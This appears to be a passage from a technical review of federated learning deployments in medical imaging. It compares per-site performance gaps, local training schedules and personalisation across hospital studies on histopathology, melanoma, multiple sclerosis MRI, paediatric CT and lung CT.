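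Three deployment studies report an overall score for every site. Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, trained on microscope slides at three German university hospitals. Schoenpflug, Bagan Benavides and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating real-world challenges*, used slides of melanoma, a skin cancer. Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, used brain MRI.

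| Task | Score at each site | Test cases | Best–worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer slides | Cologne 0.661, Essen 0.777, Leipzig 0.854 | 7, 7, 7 | 0.19 |
| Bowel cancer slides | Cologne 0.822, Essen 0.748, Leipzig 0.691 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.13 |
| Melanoma slides | Dermatology 0.69, retrospective 0.75, TuPro 0.80 | 13, 20, 80 | 0.11 |
| Multiple sclerosis MRI | Site A 0.80, site B 0.71, site C 0.66 | 44, 78, 10 | 0.14 |

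(Essen's breast cancer score follows from the published average of 0.764. The melanoma scores are F1 scores, which for pixels are the same as Dice, averaged over the classes.)

These gaps are larger than those in most of the simulated prostate experiments, but the tasks differ and some of the test sets are tiny.

### TheODen at Cologne, Essen and Leipzig

Babendererde and colleagues wrote TheODen, software that lets hospitals train models together without opening their firewalls. The breast and bowel cancer slides came from public datasets that the researchers had placed at the hospitals, so the scores do not describe those hospitals' own patients. Leipzig scored highest on breast cancer and lowest on bowel cancer.

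For bowel cancer, Cologne and Essen trained on slides from Cologne, and Leipzig trained on slides from Munich. Babendererde and colleagues suggest that client drift may explain Leipzig's low score, but the results give this little support. Cologne's and Essen's scores differ by 0.074 although their slides came from the same hospital, while Essen's and Leipzig's differ by only 0.057. The gap between sites was also wider on breast cancer, where the sites shared one public dataset. With one or two test cases per site, a single difficult slide could produce any of the bowel cancer differences.

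The shared model averaged 0.754 on bowel cancer, compared with 0.719 for pooled training. Four test cases are too few to show that federated training is better, but the result gives no sign that it did harm. The deployment's main achievement was running standard FedAvg across three hospital networks, one of them on an unstable Wi-Fi connection.

### Melanoma slides and the number of local epochs

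Schoenpflug and colleagues trained a model to find tumour tissue in three separate cohorts of patients. One computer was at the company Roche in California and two were at institutions in Zürich. They varied how many times each site went through its data (local epochs) before the server averaged the models:

| Local epochs per round | Dermatology | Retrospective | TuPro | Gap | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
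| 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 4 days |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 10.3 days |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 25.2 days |

Increasing local training from one epoch to 20 between averaging rounds raised every cohort's score by 0.19 or 0.20 and left the gap between cohorts almost unchanged. If client drift were the main cause of the gap, averaging less often should have widened it.

The sites may have gained simply because they trained for longer. Training stopped when the score had not improved for 20 rounds. That means 20 passes through the data without improvement with one local epoch per round, but 400 with 20 local epochs. The runs with one local epoch may have stopped too early. A comparison with the same total number of passes would separate the effect of longer training from the effect of more local epochs per round.

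In the first experiment with all three cohorts, a model trained only on the nine training and validation cases from dermatology, the weakest cohort, scored 0.11 higher on the dermatology test set than the shared model did. That difference is as large as the gap between the cohorts, so hard images probably do not explain dermatology's low score. Models trained on either of the other two cohorts scored below 0.35 on the dermatology slides, while the dermatology model scored above 0.5 on the other cohorts' slides. Schoenpflug and colleagues think the dermatology slides vary more in appearance, which would help a model trained on them to handle other slides.

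### Multiple sclerosis at three sites

Hindawi and colleagues trained on 380 scans of patients with multiple sclerosis. Site A held data from an earlier Roche trial, and sites B and C were academic hospitals in Switzerland and Germany. Site B supplied 65% of the training scans, yet its test score was nine points below site A's. The standard error of that difference is about two points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The five-point difference between B and C could easily be chance, because C had only ten test scans. The typical lesion volume at C was also about half that at the other sites, which tends to lower Dice scores.

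The researchers could compare the shared model with local training only at site A, the best-scoring site, where the local model scored 0.88 and the shared one 0.80. It is therefore unknown whether sites B and C gained from the shared model. Training a local model for comparison requires technical expertise, which Hindawi and colleagues say is not always available.

The shared model also made different types of error at different sites, marking too much area at A and too little at C. At A, it found 89% of the lesion area, but only 74% of what it marked was lesion. The local model found 85%, and 90% of what it marked was lesion. At C, the shared model found 64% of the lesion area, and 74% of what it marked was lesion. Differences in outlining habits or scanners could produce this pattern.

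More local training had the opposite effect from the one in the melanoma study. Performance dropped abruptly when the sites trained for more than one epoch per round. Training for more than 50 rounds helped some sites and hurt others, so Hindawi and colleagues chose 50 as a compromise. The choice of when to stop therefore affects fairness across sites, and readers can't see this effect if a paper reports only the final model.

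### Local models as a comparison in Utrecht and Heidelberg

Ding and colleagues had local models from both sites. They outlined organs in CT scans of children about to have radiotherapy, using 229 scans from Utrecht and 81 from Heidelberg. Utrecht scanned children only on their backs, while Heidelberg scanned many on their left side. The shared model started from Utrecht's local model, so one might expect it to favour Utrecht.

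On Heidelberg's test scans, the shared model had a higher average Dice score than the hospital's own model for five of nine organs, including a gain of 0.06 for the right kidney. At Utrecht, the shared model was significantly worse than the local one only for the lungs, by less than 0.001. Each local model did noticeably worse at the other hospital.

Despite similar site averages, the shared model completely missed the left kidney in three Heidelberg scans from two children. This is a serious failure because a radiotherapy plan needs every kidney marked. One child's kidney lay unusually low, near the hip, and all three models missed it. The other child's was very small, and the shared model labelled it as bowel in both of that child's scans.

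### Six German hospitals and the effect of adding sites

In *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024) trained a model across six German university hospitals, using lung CT scans of each hospital's own patients. Radiologists at three hospitals outlined the diseased areas by hand, while the other three hospitals corrected computer-generated outlines. The server weighted every hospital equally.

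The method with the best average ranking was a simple form of personalisation in which each hospital averages the predictions of the shared model and its own local model. Hospitals with poor local models gained the most from taking part, which is desirable because it narrows the performance gap by helping the weakest hospitals.

Adding more hospitals did not help on average. With personalisation, the mean Dice was 0.47 for a federation of the three hand-outlining hospitals and 0.41 for a federation of the other three. A federation of all six scored 0.44, the average of the two. The error in the measured volume of disease was larger with six hospitals than with either group of three, although that measure is very uncertain. Bujotzek and colleagues attribute these results to the different ways of outlining, which they discovered by counting the separate pieces in each hospital's outlines. They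 suggest automatic checks that could predict, before training starts, whether a hospital should join.
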